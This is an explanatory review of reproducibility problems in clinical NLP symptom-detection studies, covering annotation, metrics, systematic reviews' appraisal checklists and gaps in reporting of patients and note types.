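# Reproducibility of clinical NLP studies that detect symptoms: missing patient details, incomplete performance figures and poorly described methods

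## What does a symptom-detection study do, and what would it mean to reproduce one?

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) is software that turns the free text of health records into data that people can count or search. One common use is symptom extraction, which means finding mentions of symptoms such as pain, fatigue or breathlessness in clinical notes and deciding whether the patient has them. Researchers use the results to follow outbreaks, look for drug side effects and predict which patients will be hospitalized. Systematic reviewers of this work keep finding papers that do not describe the patients, give only part of the performance results, or describe the method in too little detail for anyone to rebuild it.

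### Why researchers look in the free text

Health records store laboratory results, prescriptions and diagnosis codes in fixed fields, and the rest as prose. The diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and hospitals use them largely for billing. Symptoms appear mostly in the prose, because coders generally record a symptom only when the clinician has not documented a diagnosis that accounts for it. For example, the record of a breathless patient with pneumonia will often have a code for pneumonia but none for breathlessness.

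Forbush, Gundlapalli and colleagues, in *Sitting on Pins and Needles*, measured part of this gap. Health care providers on their team read one note for each of 750 US veterans and marked every place where the clinician had kept the patient's own way of describing a symptom ("My head feels like it was hit by a sledgehammer"). They found 543 such expressions and compared them with the codes for the same visit. Codes alone would have captured 193 (36%).

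That 36% covers only colloquial expressions, not the 5,031 symptom mentions in ordinary clinical terms that the same reviewers marked. Forbush and colleagues counted an expression as captured if it was a plausible manifestation of any coded diagnosis, which raised the figure. A code named the symptom itself only twice, both times for headache. However, 176 of the 750 notes had no codes at all, which lowered the figure.

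Crabb, Lyons and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of International Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems, Tenth Revision*, reviewed the records of 2,201 patients who had a COVID-19 test at one US health system. The notes recorded shortness of breath in 1,399 of them, and codes identified 24% of those patients. When a code for breathlessness was present, it was correct 93% of the time, so the main problem with codes is missed cases rather than false positives.

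### One study from start to finish

In *Large Language Model Symptom Identification From Clinical Text*, McMurry, Phelan and colleagues (2025) looked for eleven symptoms of respiratory infection in emergency department notes. Their study is a good example because its steps are easy to follow.

Eligible notes came from emergency patients with a COVID-19 diagnosis between March 2020 and May 2022, either at Boston Children's Hospital (aged 21 or younger) or at 21 emergency departments in Indiana (any age). For the Boston sample, an older program, cTAKES, first marked likely symptoms, and the researchers then picked notes so that each symptom had at least 30 positive examples. This is sensible for rare symptoms such as loss of smell, but the share of positive notes in the sample no longer matches the share in the emergency department.

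Next, people read the notes and record which symptoms each patient has. Their labels become the reference standard for scoring the software. Three Boston experts wrote an annotation guideline, the rules for what counts as a symptom mention. They labelled notes independently, settled their disagreements and revised the rules, repeating the process until they reached consensus. Such rules settle questions whose answers an outsider could not guess. In an earlier study from the same group, *Moving Biosurveillance Beyond Coded Data Using AI for Symptom Detection* (McMurry, Zipursky and colleagues, 2024), labellers were told to count only symptoms of the present illness and to ignore past history, family history and the reasons for unrelated medicines. Under that rule, an instruction to use an inhaler "as needed for difficulty breathing" does not count as breathlessness. A team with a looser rule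 would count it and would then give the same software a different score.

Researchers check the labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement, often with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 30% of notes as positive at random will agree on about 58% of them (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they agree on 95%, kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.95 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.88. The labellers in the 2025 study averaged 0.96. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) reported 0.75 on a different set of notes and a wider range of heart and lung symptoms. Even perfect agreement would only establish what the clinician wrote down. Crabb and colleagues avoid the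 phrase "gold standard" because a clinician at a busy drive-through testing site may not document every symptom.

Then someone has to build the system, and there are roughly three ways to do it.

- **Hand-written rules.** The 2024 McMurry study relied mainly on a dictionary of terms for each symptom, which cTAKES matched against the notes.
- **A trained classifier.** The developers show a model many labelled notes and it learns to sort new ones. Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, did this with two Dutch language models and needed at least 800 labelled notes for adequate performance.
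- **A large language model (LLM) with written instructions.** This is what the 2025 McMurry study tested, and the approach needs no training examples.

"We used an LLM" is a very incomplete description, though. McMurry and colleagues wrote five prompts, ranging from a short one that told the model to act as a chart reviewer to a long one with synonyms and criteria for every symptom. They combined these with four ways of converting the model's answer into a table, which made 20 strategies for each of four models. They used 103 development notes to choose among them. GPT-4 did best with a prompt that listed inclusion criteria, and GPT-3.5 did best with the short one. Bai and colleagues deleted any model output that contained words such as "possible", "implied" or "normal", so another team would need the word list to reproduce their system.

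Developers have to handle negation whichever approach they take. "Denies chest pain" contains the words "chest pain" but means the patient has none. Among the 2,000 Dutch general-practice patients that Spiero and colleagues studied, doctors had recorded something about breathlessness for 51.4%, and in 24% of those cases they had recorded that it was absent. A plain word search would get about a quarter of those cases wrong. The long-standing NegEx algorithm addresses this by searching for trigger words such as "no" or "denies" near the symptom, and the 2024 McMurry pipeline combined it with a language model trained to recognise negation. Developers using an LLM can instruct it in the prompt to skip denied symptoms, as Bai and colleagues did.

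Researchers also have to decide how to label symptoms that go unmentioned. Spiero and colleagues used three labels (present, absent, not reported), while Crabb and colleagues merged unmentioned symptoms with absent ones for their main analysis. When Crabb and colleagues instead assumed that every unmentioned symptom was present, the sensitivity of codes for breathlessness fell from 0.24 to 0.21. The choice made little difference there, but readers can know this only because the team ran both analyses.

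The last step is to score the system on held-out notes, which the developers have not used to build or tune it. McMurry and colleagues held out 202 Boston notes. If they had reported the best of 20 strategies using the same notes they used to pick it, its score would have been too high. On the held-out notes, GPT-4 reached an F1 score (a combined measure, defined below) of 91.4%, compared with 45.1% for diagnosis codes.

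To score a model, a study must first choose whether to count mentions, sentences, notes or patients. Bai and colleagues at first scored each note and averaged the results, giving full marks when the labellers and the model both found nothing. They recognised that this could inflate the result, because many of their test notes contained no relevant symptom, so they also calculated scores from individual symptoms pooled across all notes. A study also needs a rule for unusable answers. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 LLMs on diagnoses rather than symptoms, and dropped any answer that was missing or could not be read as yes or no. This made little difference for most models, but it removed 65% of one model's answers, and counting those as errors would have cut that model's F1 score from 58.7% to 5.4%.

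### The scores, on an invented detector

Suppose a hospital builds a breathlessness detector and tests it on 1,000 labelled notes. The unit of analysis is the note. The labellers found breathlessness in 300 notes, so the prevalence in the test set is 30%.

| | Detector flags the note | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless, according to the labellers | 270 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 300 |
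| Not breathless, according to the labellers | 35 (false positives) | 665 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 305 | 695 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of true cases that the detector finds | 270 / (270 + 30) | 0.90 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of flagged notes that are true cases | 270 / (270 + 35) | 0.885 |
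| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the detector leaves unflagged | 665 / (665 + 35) | 0.95 |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.885 × 0.90 / (0.885 + 0.90) | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | Share of all notes that the detector gets right | (270 + 665) / 1,000 | 0.935 |

Accuracy is the least informative of these measures when cases are in the minority. A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.70 on these notes without finding a single case. The F1 score avoids this problem because it ignores true negatives and because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. But this also means that F1 reflects performance on the 700 notes without breathlessness only through the 35 false alarms. Precision, unlike recall and specificity, changes directly with the prevalence of the symptom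 in the test set.

A study of several symptoms has four counts for each symptom, which the researchers must combine to get an overall score. Micro-averaging adds up the counts first and calculates one score from the totals, so common symptoms dominate. Macro-averaging calculates a score for each symptom and takes the mean, so a rare symptom weighs as much as a common one. McMurry and colleagues chose micro-averaging in 2025 to be fairer to the diagnosis codes, which did very badly on some symptoms.

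### What repeating the study could mean

A second team could check the invented detector in three ways. In a reproduction, it would rerun the same software on the same 1,000 notes and labels to see whether recall again comes out at 0.90. In a replication, it would collect and label new notes, build a detector by the published method and see whether that one also works well. In an external validation, it would score the finished detector, unchanged, on notes from another hospital, period or group of patients. McMurry and colleagues did an external validation with their 308 Indiana notes, on which they ran GPT-4 with the instructions chosen in Boston.

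Replication and external validation both use new notes, but replication tests a rebuilt detector, while external validation tests the original one. If a rebuilt detector works well at a second hospital, the method is sound, but the original could still fail there, for example because it depends on the first hospital's abbreviations.

Not everyone uses the words this way. In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) compared definitions from six sources and found them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, calls a result "reproduced" if a different team obtains it using some of the original authors' materials, and "replicated" if that team uses none of them. It originally used the two terms the other way round. Under another scheme in the review, running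 the same code on different data counts as replication, which would make the Indiana test a replication. Readers who are told that a study "was replicated" therefore have to find out what the second team kept and what it changed.

*Three Dimensions of Reproducibility in Natural Language Processing*, by Cohen, Xia and colleagues, distinguishes three things that a rerun of a study might reproduce: a value, a finding and a conclusion. A value is a number, such as the recall of 0.90. A finding is a comparison between values, for example that the detector has higher recall than diagnosis codes on the same notes. A conclusion is a broader statement based on the findings, perhaps that hospitals should count breathlessness from notes rather than codes. If a rerun of the invented study gave a recall of 0.87, it would not reproduce the value, but it would very likely reproduce the finding and the conclusion.

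Cohen and colleagues arrived at the distinction partly through a mistake of their own. When they compared how often negation occurs in clinical notes and in journal articles, a bug made their program undercount negations in the articles. Fixing it raised the articles' average from 31 to 53 negations per 10,000 words, but clinical notes still had far more (111), so the conclusion that the two kinds of text differ held. Numbers can also reproduce when a conclusion does not. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) rechecked measures of machine-translation quality and got numbers mostly close to the published ones, but could not confirm that the newer measures beat the older ones. Whether a study reproduced therefore depends on the level at which the results are compared.

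### What each kind of repetition needs

| | Notes | System | What the second team needs from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The same | The same | The notes and labels, the division into development and test sets, the code, and every setting and version |
| Replication | New | Rebuilt by the same method | The rules for choosing patients and notes, the annotation guideline, the unit of analysis, the treatment of negation and silence, and the full recipe for the system |
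| External validation | From another site, period or population | The finished original, unchanged | The system itself, its definition of the symptom, a description of the original patients, and the original counts for comparison |

Reproduction has the most requirements. Those that Belz and colleagues gather from earlier work include code, data, parameter settings, software and dataset versions, random seeds (the starting numbers for any random step), the run-time environment and the hardware. For an LLM, the settings include the exact model version, the verbatim prompt and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies from run to run. Relying on a service run by someone else adds a risk that documentation cannot remove. Cohen and colleagues recall a text-mining study that depended on such a service, where one of the software libraries stopped working two hours after they had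 submitted the paper.

Access to the notes is usually the main obstacle to reproducing clinical studies, because the notes contain confidential patient information. McMurry and colleagues published the code for their 2025 study under an open licence, along with the verbatim prompts, model versions, patient demographics and raw counts behind the scores. Another hospital could use this material to test the system on its own patients or repeat the method from the beginning. But the notes were not released, so only someone with access to the Boston records could check the 91.4%. Federal law also restricted Forbush and colleagues' labelled notes to the Veterans Affairs department's own researchers. Bai and colleagues used MTSamples, a public collection of medical transcriptions, so an outside team can obtain the text, but it would still need the experts' labels to recompute the scores.

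## What have the systematic reviews found, and how did they judge the studies?

Systematic reviewers search the literature by a stated method, keep the papers that meet fixed criteria and record the same items from each one. The review closest to symptom detection, from 2019, covers how researchers had used clinical NLP to process or analyse symptoms in the free text of health records. The reviewers searched PubMed and EMBASE, two databases of medical literature, in February 2018, screened 1,964 records and kept 27 papers.

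The reviewers defined symptoms narrowly, as things the patient feels, such as pain, nausea or low mood. They excluded fever, cough and vomiting because a clinician can observe or measure them. Even so, only 14 of the 27 papers presented symptom information as a primary outcome. Many of the others used symptoms for another purpose, such as finding patients with multiple sclerosis or predicting hospital readmission. Researchers with such aims have less reason to describe their symptom extraction in detail.

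### Eight indicators for 27 symptom studies

The 2019 reviewers did not attempt a formal quality assessment, because nobody had set a reporting standard for NLP papers. They checked each paper for eight indicators instead:

- a clearly defined purpose
- symptoms as a primary outcome
- an adequate description of the approach
- the number of documents
- the number of patients
- any demographic information about the patients
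- evaluation metrics
- a comparison of the system's output with something else

Every study met at least four indicators, nine met seven or more, and one met all eight. The median was six, but the indicators are fairly easy to meet. Reporting a single metric of any kind was enough for the seventh, and a comparison with manual review was enough for the eighth, although the reviewers counted only six studies with a "true comparative evaluation" against another algorithm. Deciding whether a description was "adequate" required judgement, and only one of two reviewers extracted the data from each paper. Another indicator, having symptoms as a primary outcome, describes a paper's topic and has little to do with its quality.

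The total is also a poor guide to how well a system works or how far to trust it. The one study that met all eight indicators, by Heintzelman and colleagues, traced pain in the records of only 33 men, all with metastatic prostate cancer. Tang and colleagues, who looked for adverse drug reactions at a children's hospital, met seven, but their precision ranged from 0.80 in emergency department notes down to 0.26 in history and physical examination notes. They should get credit on a reporting indicator for publishing the low figures, but anyone who took seven out of eight as a grade for the software would badly misjudge it.

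The 27 papers do not necessarily describe 27 different systems. Byrd and colleagues and Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, whose papers were among the nine high scorers, both searched more than 3.3 million primary care notes for signs and symptoms of heart failure. They reported identical precision (0.925) and recall (0.896), so they very probably used the same program.

The reviewers were less satisfied than one might expect from the totals. They were struck that only a third of the papers gave any demographic information, and they asked for shared algorithms, a formal reporting standard and fuller descriptions of patients.

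### Five reviews of neighbouring work

Later reviews covered related uses of clinical NLP, so most of their findings apply only indirectly to symptom detection. *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts* (Kersloot, van Putten and colleagues, 2020) covers software that links phrases in notes to an ontology, a formal vocabulary in which "short of breath" and "dyspnoea" can share one code. *The reporting quality of natural language processing studies* (Davidson, Poon and colleagues, 2021) covers radiology reports, which are short, use a restricted vocabulary and describe what a scan shows rather than what a patient feels. *Assessment of Electronic Health Record for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) covers cancer records, from which NLP is usually used to extract diagnoses and tumour stages.

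Two reviews from 2026 come closer to symptoms. *Natural language processing for geriatric syndromes* (Rahman, Guellil and colleagues, 2026) covered twelve conditions common in old age. Some of these, such as incontinence and weight loss, are symptoms or close to it, but the two that researchers studied most were dementia (a diagnosis) and falls (an event). *A scoping review of applications of natural language processing for chronic pain* (Rajwal, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2026) did cover a symptom, but only 12 of its 34 studies used health records. Others used social media posts or patient interviews, and some of the 12 were designed to predict opioid misuse rather than to extract mentions of pain.

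| Review | Search | Papers kept | Method of appraisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom review of 2019 | 2 databases, to February 2018 | 27 | Eight indicators of the reviewers' own |
| Kersloot and colleagues | 6 databases, to December 2019 | 77 | Items from four existing guidelines, no score |
| Davidson and colleagues | Google Scholar, January 2015 to October 2019 | 164 | Fifteen criteria of the reviewers' own |
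| Wang and colleagues | 6 databases, January 2010 to September 2020 | 123 | Three levels of replicability and a rigour score from 0 to 4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10 databases, to November 2024 | 65 | PROBAST, an established tool for judging prediction models |
| Rajwal and colleagues | 5 databases, January 2014 to September 2025 | 34 | Two checklists adapted from existing tools |

The reviews by Wang's and Rajwal's teams are scoping reviews, which map a field and often do not grade the studies. Four of the six literature searches ended by September 2020, before researchers began instructing LLMs to read notes. The two newer reviews include few studies that used LLMs this way, with two of 65 in the review on geriatric syndromes and seven of 34 in the review on chronic pain. The judgments below therefore mostly concern rule-based systems and trained classifiers.

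### The two harshest verdicts

Davidson and colleagues focused on reporting quality, which they assessed against 15 criteria. These covered the source of the clinical reports, the sizes of the datasets, the human labelling, precision and recall, and reproducibility (external validation, available data and available code). The median study met five criteria, and eight criteria were each met by fewer than half of the studies. The reviewers concluded that reporting was too poor for the studies to be compared, reproduced or replicated.

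But their list measures more than reporting. Studies got credit for having more than 200 items in the dataset and for testing the system at another institution, so a paper that openly reported no such test would still get no credit for it. Another criterion was whether the scans came from comparable machines. Only 11 of the 164 studies gave any information on the machines, and the criterion would not apply to a study of symptoms in clinical notes. A median of five out of 15 is a low score on this list, but it cannot be compared with six out of eight on another.

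The same team checked whether better-reported studies had better or worse results. They divided the studies at the median of five criteria, plotted precision, recall and F1, and saw no clear pattern. This is weak evidence either way because the systems did very different tasks, the reviewers judged the plots by eye, and the plots could not include papers that published none of the three measures.

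Wang and colleagues gave each of their 123 cancer papers two grades. The first was for whether another team could replicate the method:

| Level | Definition | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No source code, and the method is not replicable | 78 (63%) |
| 2 | No source code; the procedure is replicable, but individual components may differ | 35 (28%) |
| 3 | Source code available | 10 (8%) |

A level 2 paper might report that the notes were split into sentences but not name the program used. A second team could follow the same steps, but its sentences might begin and end in different places.

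The other grade covered the rigour of the evaluation. Each paper started with four points and lost one for each of these flaws: an unclear or missing description of the evaluation, a narrow or small evaluation, an unclear division between training and test data, and no sign of quality control such as a measure of inter-annotator agreement. Five papers scored four, 21 scored zero, and the median was two.

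The replicability scale is cruder than its labels suggest. A paper with code is at level 3 even if the code doesn't run or nobody else can obtain suitable notes to run it on. The scale also has no obvious level for a paper with a complete description but no code, since level 2 assumes that some components are uncertain. The rigour score, as Wang and colleagues define it, doesn't distinguish weak methods from unreported ones, so a team that measured annotator agreement but didn't report it loses the same point as a team that never measured it.

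There are also innocent reasons for a gap. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers had already published an evaluation of their software. Others used the extracted text only as input to a second model, and evaluated that model instead. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their grading involved subjective judgement. The 78 papers out of 123 are still a large share, but another team might well draw the boundary between levels 1 and 2 differently.

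### Not done, or not reported?

Kersloot and colleagues took items from four general reporting guidelines for medical research, recorded what each paper contained without scoring it, and used the results to write 16 recommendations. Of 256 papers describing a system that mapped notes to an ontology, 68 contained no evaluation of it. The reviewers excluded these, as well as papers that named NLP as their method without describing its implementation. Excluding the worst-reported papers made the remaining 77 a favourable sample.

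Even in this sample, the reviewers found that 22 studies had no validation on unseen data and 68 had no external validation. In 23 papers, researchers claimed that their system would generalise, but only five of those papers had tested the claim externally. Many papers did not describe their algorithms in enough detail for another team to replicate them.

The abstract describes 22 studies that "did not perform a validation", but the results label this category "not performed or not listed". The study-by-study table suggests that the difference is small, with three of the 22 marked as "not listed". More importantly, 12 of the 22 applied an existing system. If those researchers tuned nothing on their own notes, every note they tested was unseen, and a separate held-out set would have added little. The criticism is much stronger for the other ten, which developed a new system or adapted existing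 components.

Rahman and colleagues gave the most favourable assessment of the six reviews. They used PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool, to assess whether the way each study chose its patients, measurements and analysis was likely to have distorted its results. They judged that most of the studies "followed rigorous methodologies". However, only one of the 65 studies had released its dataset, and only seven provided their annotation guidelines.

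These findings are compatible because PROBAST mainly assesses risk of bias, which is different from repeatability. A careful study can be impossible for others to repeat if it uses confidential notes and describes its methods only briefly.

The reviewers did not fully separate poor reporting from risk of bias. They rated nine studies at high risk of bias for their participants. Four of these had very small samples, the smallest being 23 patients. The other five were rated high risk because they did not state their patients' ages. Those patients may have been suitable, but a reader cannot tell.

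One study in the same review had a design flaw of the kind a bias tool can catch. The researchers divided their notes into training and test sets without keeping each patient's notes together. A model could then be trained and tested on notes from the same patient, which makes its score look better than it would be on new patients. Full reporting would not have fixed this, although it did let the reviewers notice it. They add that researchers in some secure data environments never see patient identifiers and so cannot split the notes by patient.

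### Two checklists, one set of papers

In the chronic pain review, Rajwal and colleagues assessed the same 34 studies with two checklists and got different results. On the first, 30 studies had a low risk of bias and four had a moderate risk. On the second, which covered reporting bias, 13 had a low risk and 21 had a moderate risk. No study was at high risk on either. The reviewers took the first result to mean that the findings "can be considered reliable", and they also listed poor reproducibility practices among the field's common problems.

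This is partly because the checklists assess different things. The first has ten items, adapted from the appraisal tools of the Joanna Briggs Institute, an evidence-review organisation. They include whether the paper states its aim, is relevant to chronic pain, describes its NLP technique and discusses its limitations. A study can meet all of these criteria and still have too few patients or unreliable labels, so thirty low-risk ratings on this checklist are weak evidence that the findings are reliable.

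The second checklist has eight items and was inspired by ROBINS-I, a tool for studies that do not assign treatments at random. Six items cover how complete the paper is, for instance whether the results include every metric named in the methods. The last two cover whether the researchers registered the study in advance and shared supplementary material or raw data. A study needed seven "yes" answers to count as low risk.

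Only five of the 34 studies had a registered protocol, so the other 29 needed a "yes" on every other question to be rated low risk. Seven of the 21 moderate-risk studies failed only on registration and access to materials, and their reports included everything promised. It is a bit odd to call these seven moderately biased, but fair to say that an outsider would struggle to check them.

The completeness items have the opposite weakness, because they check only whether a paper reports what it said it would. Researchers who promise precision, recall and specificity but omit specificity fail the item on metrics, while those who promise and report only an F1 score pass, although they give readers less information. The checklist can therefore reveal selective reporting, but not whether researchers planned to report enough.

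The scoring also had problems. One reviewer appraised the studies, with input from senior colleagues when needed, and the team did not record agreement statistics. The published bands on the first checklist overlap, so a study with exactly five "yes" answers counts as both moderate and high. Since no study was rated high, either none scored five or the reviewers rated those that did as moderate.

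### What reading papers can establish

The six teams drew their results from published papers, and none reports rerunning the systems it reviewed, which limits what their findings on "reproducibility" can show. Wang and colleagues, for example, assessed the reproducibility of NLP methods by looking for shared code and sufficient detail. This is a reasonable measure, but it doesn't show that anyone tried and failed to reproduce the 78 papers at level 1. The original researchers may still have working code that would produce exactly the same numbers.

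Conversely, a paper can contain every item on a checklist and still have a bug in its code, as Cohen and colleagues discovered with their own count of negations. Reviewers would have found nothing missing from that paper.

The reviews show that papers usually leave out something an outsider needs to repeat the work or judge it. This matters in itself, because most outsiders have only the paper. However, none of the reviews estimates how often the results would actually reproduce.

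The reviewers worked with different databases, subjects and checklists, and all of them found important information missing, including Rahman's team, whose overall verdict was favourable. However, the six reviews are not fully independent. Three researchers (Casey, Wu and Alex) are authors of both the radiology review and the geriatric one. Some primary studies also appear more than once. For example, the prostate cancer pain study that met all eight indicators in 2019 is also among the 123 cancer papers. Although the exact percentages clearly depend on the team and checklist, the general finding that important information is missing does not seem to depend on any one of them.

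### Why nobody could pool the results

None of the six review teams produced a meta-analysis, the usual way to get a single answer to how well software detects symptoms. A meta-analysis combines estimates of the same quantity from many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Davidson and colleagues wrote that the variety of studies ruled one out, Kersloot and colleagues considered the publications too heterogeneous to compare, and Rahman and colleagues pointed to the range of tasks and metrics.

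The 2019 symptom review shows why results are hard to combine across studies. Its table of results includes a sensitivity of 0.62 for any chest pain, an F-measure of 0.95 for mentions of pain, an area under the curve of 0.90 for confirming multiple sclerosis and a C-statistic of 0.74 for predicting readmission. The last two measure how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. An average of these four numbers would be meaningless. Kersloot and colleagues counted 20 different performance measures in the 77 papers they reviewed.

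Reporting the same measure in every study would not be enough to make their results comparable. Recall per mention differs from recall per patient because a detector can miss four of a patient's five mentions of pain and still identify the patient correctly. Precision and F1 also vary with prevalence. Researchers often enrich their test notes with positive examples, as McMurry and colleagues did in Boston, so two teams could publish different F1 scores for identical software.

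Meta-analysts also need the counts behind each result, or something equivalent, to decide how much weight to give a study. The hypothetical breathlessness detector described earlier found 270 of 300 true cases, a recall of 0.90 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.93. A detector that found 27 of 30 would also have a recall of 0.90, but its interval would run from about 0.79 to nearly 1, so the first study should get far more weight. In Kersloot and colleagues' sample, only 12 of the 77 papers included the counts in a confusion matrix, the table of true and false positives and negatives.

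Better reporting would therefore remove only one of the obstacles to pooling results. If studies reported full counts, reviewers could probably pool those that looked for the same symptom in the same kind of note and scored results per patient. Even with complete reporting, it would not make sense to combine studies of chest pain with studies of readmission risk.

Rahman and colleagues came closest to a pooled result, plotting F1 scores by type of method for the studies that reported one or gave enough data to calculate it. Rule-based systems had the highest mean and median. This does not show that rules work better than trained models for geriatric syndromes, and the reviewers warn against comparing the studies directly. They used only the best-performing method from each paper, which favours whichever method its authors had tuned most. They also suggest that rules do particularly well on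 consistent wording and on smaller, balanced datasets.

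## What do papers leave out about the patients and their notes?

Of the 27 papers in the 2019 symptom review, only nine gave any demographic information about the patients, such as age, sex or ethnicity. Seven did not report how many patients they included, and seven did not report how many documents. Only one paper, on adverse drug reactions at a children's hospital, was about children.

Each of the 27 papers gave a patient count, a document count or both. Six of the seven papers without a document count described the patients' demographics, but none of the seven without a patient count did. Some teams seem to have thought of themselves as studying patients and others as studying text, and to have left out the details that interested them less. Only three papers gave demographics and both counts.

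Three later reviews allow a rough comparison. Rahman and colleagues counted several of these details in their 65 studies of geriatric syndromes. Osman, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *The use of natural language processing for the identification of ageing syndromes*, covered 22 studies of similar conditions, including falls, delirium and incontinence. Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models for Social Determinants*, covered 142 studies of social circumstances such as housing and employment. (This is a separate review from the one on chronic pain.)

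| Papers with no… | 2019 symptom review (27 papers) | Rahman and colleagues (65) | Osman and colleagues (22) | Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues (142) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 7 | 11 | 6 | no count |
| Sex | no count | 20 | 14 | no count |
| Age | no count | 22 (no mean age) | 15 | no count |
| Ethnicity | no count | no count | 18 | no count |
| Demographics of any kind | 18 | no count | 13 | 65 |
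| Number of documents | 7 | no count | 6 | no count |

Between 46% and 67% of papers gave no demographics, depending on the review. The lowest figure comes from the newest review, but this is weak evidence of progress because the reviews cover different topics. Also, only 93 of the 142 studies of social circumstances used health records. Others used sources such as social media, where researchers often can't find out who the writers are.

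Rahman and colleagues' geriatric review included studies whose reported mean or median age was at least 50. Of the 65 studies, 43 gave a mean, and some of the other 22 may have given a median instead.

Some papers also left out the number of documents they used. Rahman and colleagues found that 31 papers reported the size of the training set and 24 reported the size of the test set. Some studies did not need a separate training set, for instance because they used hand-written rules. But the reviewers add that many papers gave the size of the cohort instead of the dataset, which makes it hard to tell how much text the researchers had.

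A "not reported" entry in a review can also be the reviewer's mistake. Osman and colleagues list no source of text for a 2012 Japanese study of falls by Toyabe, but Rahman and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study and name four sources, including progress notes and incident reports. Several other papers with gaps in Osman's tables tested or refined software from an earlier paper, which may contain the missing details. The two reviews also share many of their studies, so their findings aren't independent. The exact counts are therefore less certain than they look, although the number of studies that don't report ethnicity, listed as 18 of 22, would still be large after any corrections.

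### One program, four kinds of note

The children's hospital study shows why the type of note matters. Researchers in Cincinnati took drug-reaction pairs, such as oxycodone and itching, that health professionals had reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. Their software searched the notes for sentences that mentioned both the drug and the reaction. Two people read 528 of these sentences and decided whether each one described a real adverse reaction.

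| Type of note | Flagged sentences reviewed | Real reactions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Progress | 360 | 165 | 0.46 |
| Discharge summary | 105 | 40 | 0.38 |
| History and physical | 58 | 15 | 0.26 |

The 0.80 for emergency notes comes from four true positives among five sentences. Its 95% confidence interval, about 0.28 to 0.99, is too wide to be very informative. The interval for history-and-physical notes, which clinicians write at admission, is roughly 0.15 to 0.39. The difference between history-and-physical notes and progress notes is much better supported, because both figures are based on a reasonable number of sentences.

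The researchers say this is because staff usually document a reaction during a hospital stay in the progress notes, not in the admission history. This is plausible, but the mix of drugs may also differ between note types. For oxycodone alone, precision was higher in history-and-physical notes (0.86) than in progress notes (0.62), though the 0.86 is based on at most 14 sentences.

Overall precision was 0.42, and more than two-thirds of the sentences used to calculate it came from progress notes. If the paper had reported only the overall figure, a hospital that planned to run the software on admission notes would have expected 42 real reactions in every 100 alerts, but would probably have got about 26.

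The same paper describes its exclusions well. The researchers used four of the hospital's 54 types of document and dropped ten hospital visits with more than 1,000 notes each, because those patients were likely to be on many drugs that might interact. Removing ten visits out of tens of thousands can't have changed much, but readers know this only because the paper gives the number. The team also extracted demographic data along with the notes, but the 2019 reviewers found no demographics in the paper.

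The type of note also affects how many cases a system can find. In *Automated System to Capture Patient Symptoms From Multitype Japanese Clinical Texts* (2024), researchers looked for peripheral neuropathy (nerve damage that causes numbness, tingling or pain) in patients on two chemotherapy drugs. Their system detected it in physicians' progress notes for 146 patients, in pharmacists' notes for 137, in nursing records for 80 and in discharge summaries for only 22. A team that had only the discharge summaries would have greatly underestimated how common this side effect was. Osman and colleagues could not find the source of the notes in seven of the 22 papers they reviewed.

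### What the other details change

How common a symptom is in a study depends largely on which patients were eligible and how ill they were. Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, in one of the 27 studies from the 2019 review, found breathlessness on exertion at least once in the records of 87% of patients with heart failure and 60% of the comparison patients. Precision generally falls as a symptom gets rarer, so a detector would have higher precision on the heart failure patients even if it worked equally well on both sets of notes. If a paper describes its sample only as "primary care patients", readers can't tell which of these groups the sample resembles.

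The timing of the notes matters for the same reason. In *Extracting Patient-Centered Outcomes from Clinical Notes in Electronic Health Records*, Gori, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) reported that among men who had their prostate removed, the prevalence of urinary incontinence was 12.7% before surgery, 71.8% three months after it and 50.2% at six months. The description "notes from prostatectomy patients" could therefore mean a sample in which incontinence is uncommon or one in which most men have it.

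Calendar dates are also useful, because record systems change. In *Identifying Probable Dementia in Undiagnosed Black and White Americans Using Machine Learning*, Shao, Todd and colleagues (2023) used US veterans' records from a period when the health service switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the diagnosis codes, so they had to build a mapping between the two. Without the dates, a reader wouldn't know about this problem.

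The writer's profession and specialty affect the vocabulary of a note. When Hyun and colleagues ran an established program on nurses' notes about cancer patients, they concluded that its dictionary needed more nursing terms and abbreviations. A word's meaning can also depend on context. Rahman and colleagues point out that "fall" may mean a physical accident or a drop in blood pressure.

When a paper doesn't state the language of its notes, a reader can usually, but not always, guess it from the country. One study in Osman's review comes from a hospital department in Switzerland, which has several official languages, and the review's tables list only the country. Most studies in this literature use English text (50 of the 65 in the geriatric review), and their methods don't always work in other languages. Chinese and Japanese, for example, are written without spaces between words, so software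 often has to work out where each word begins and ends.

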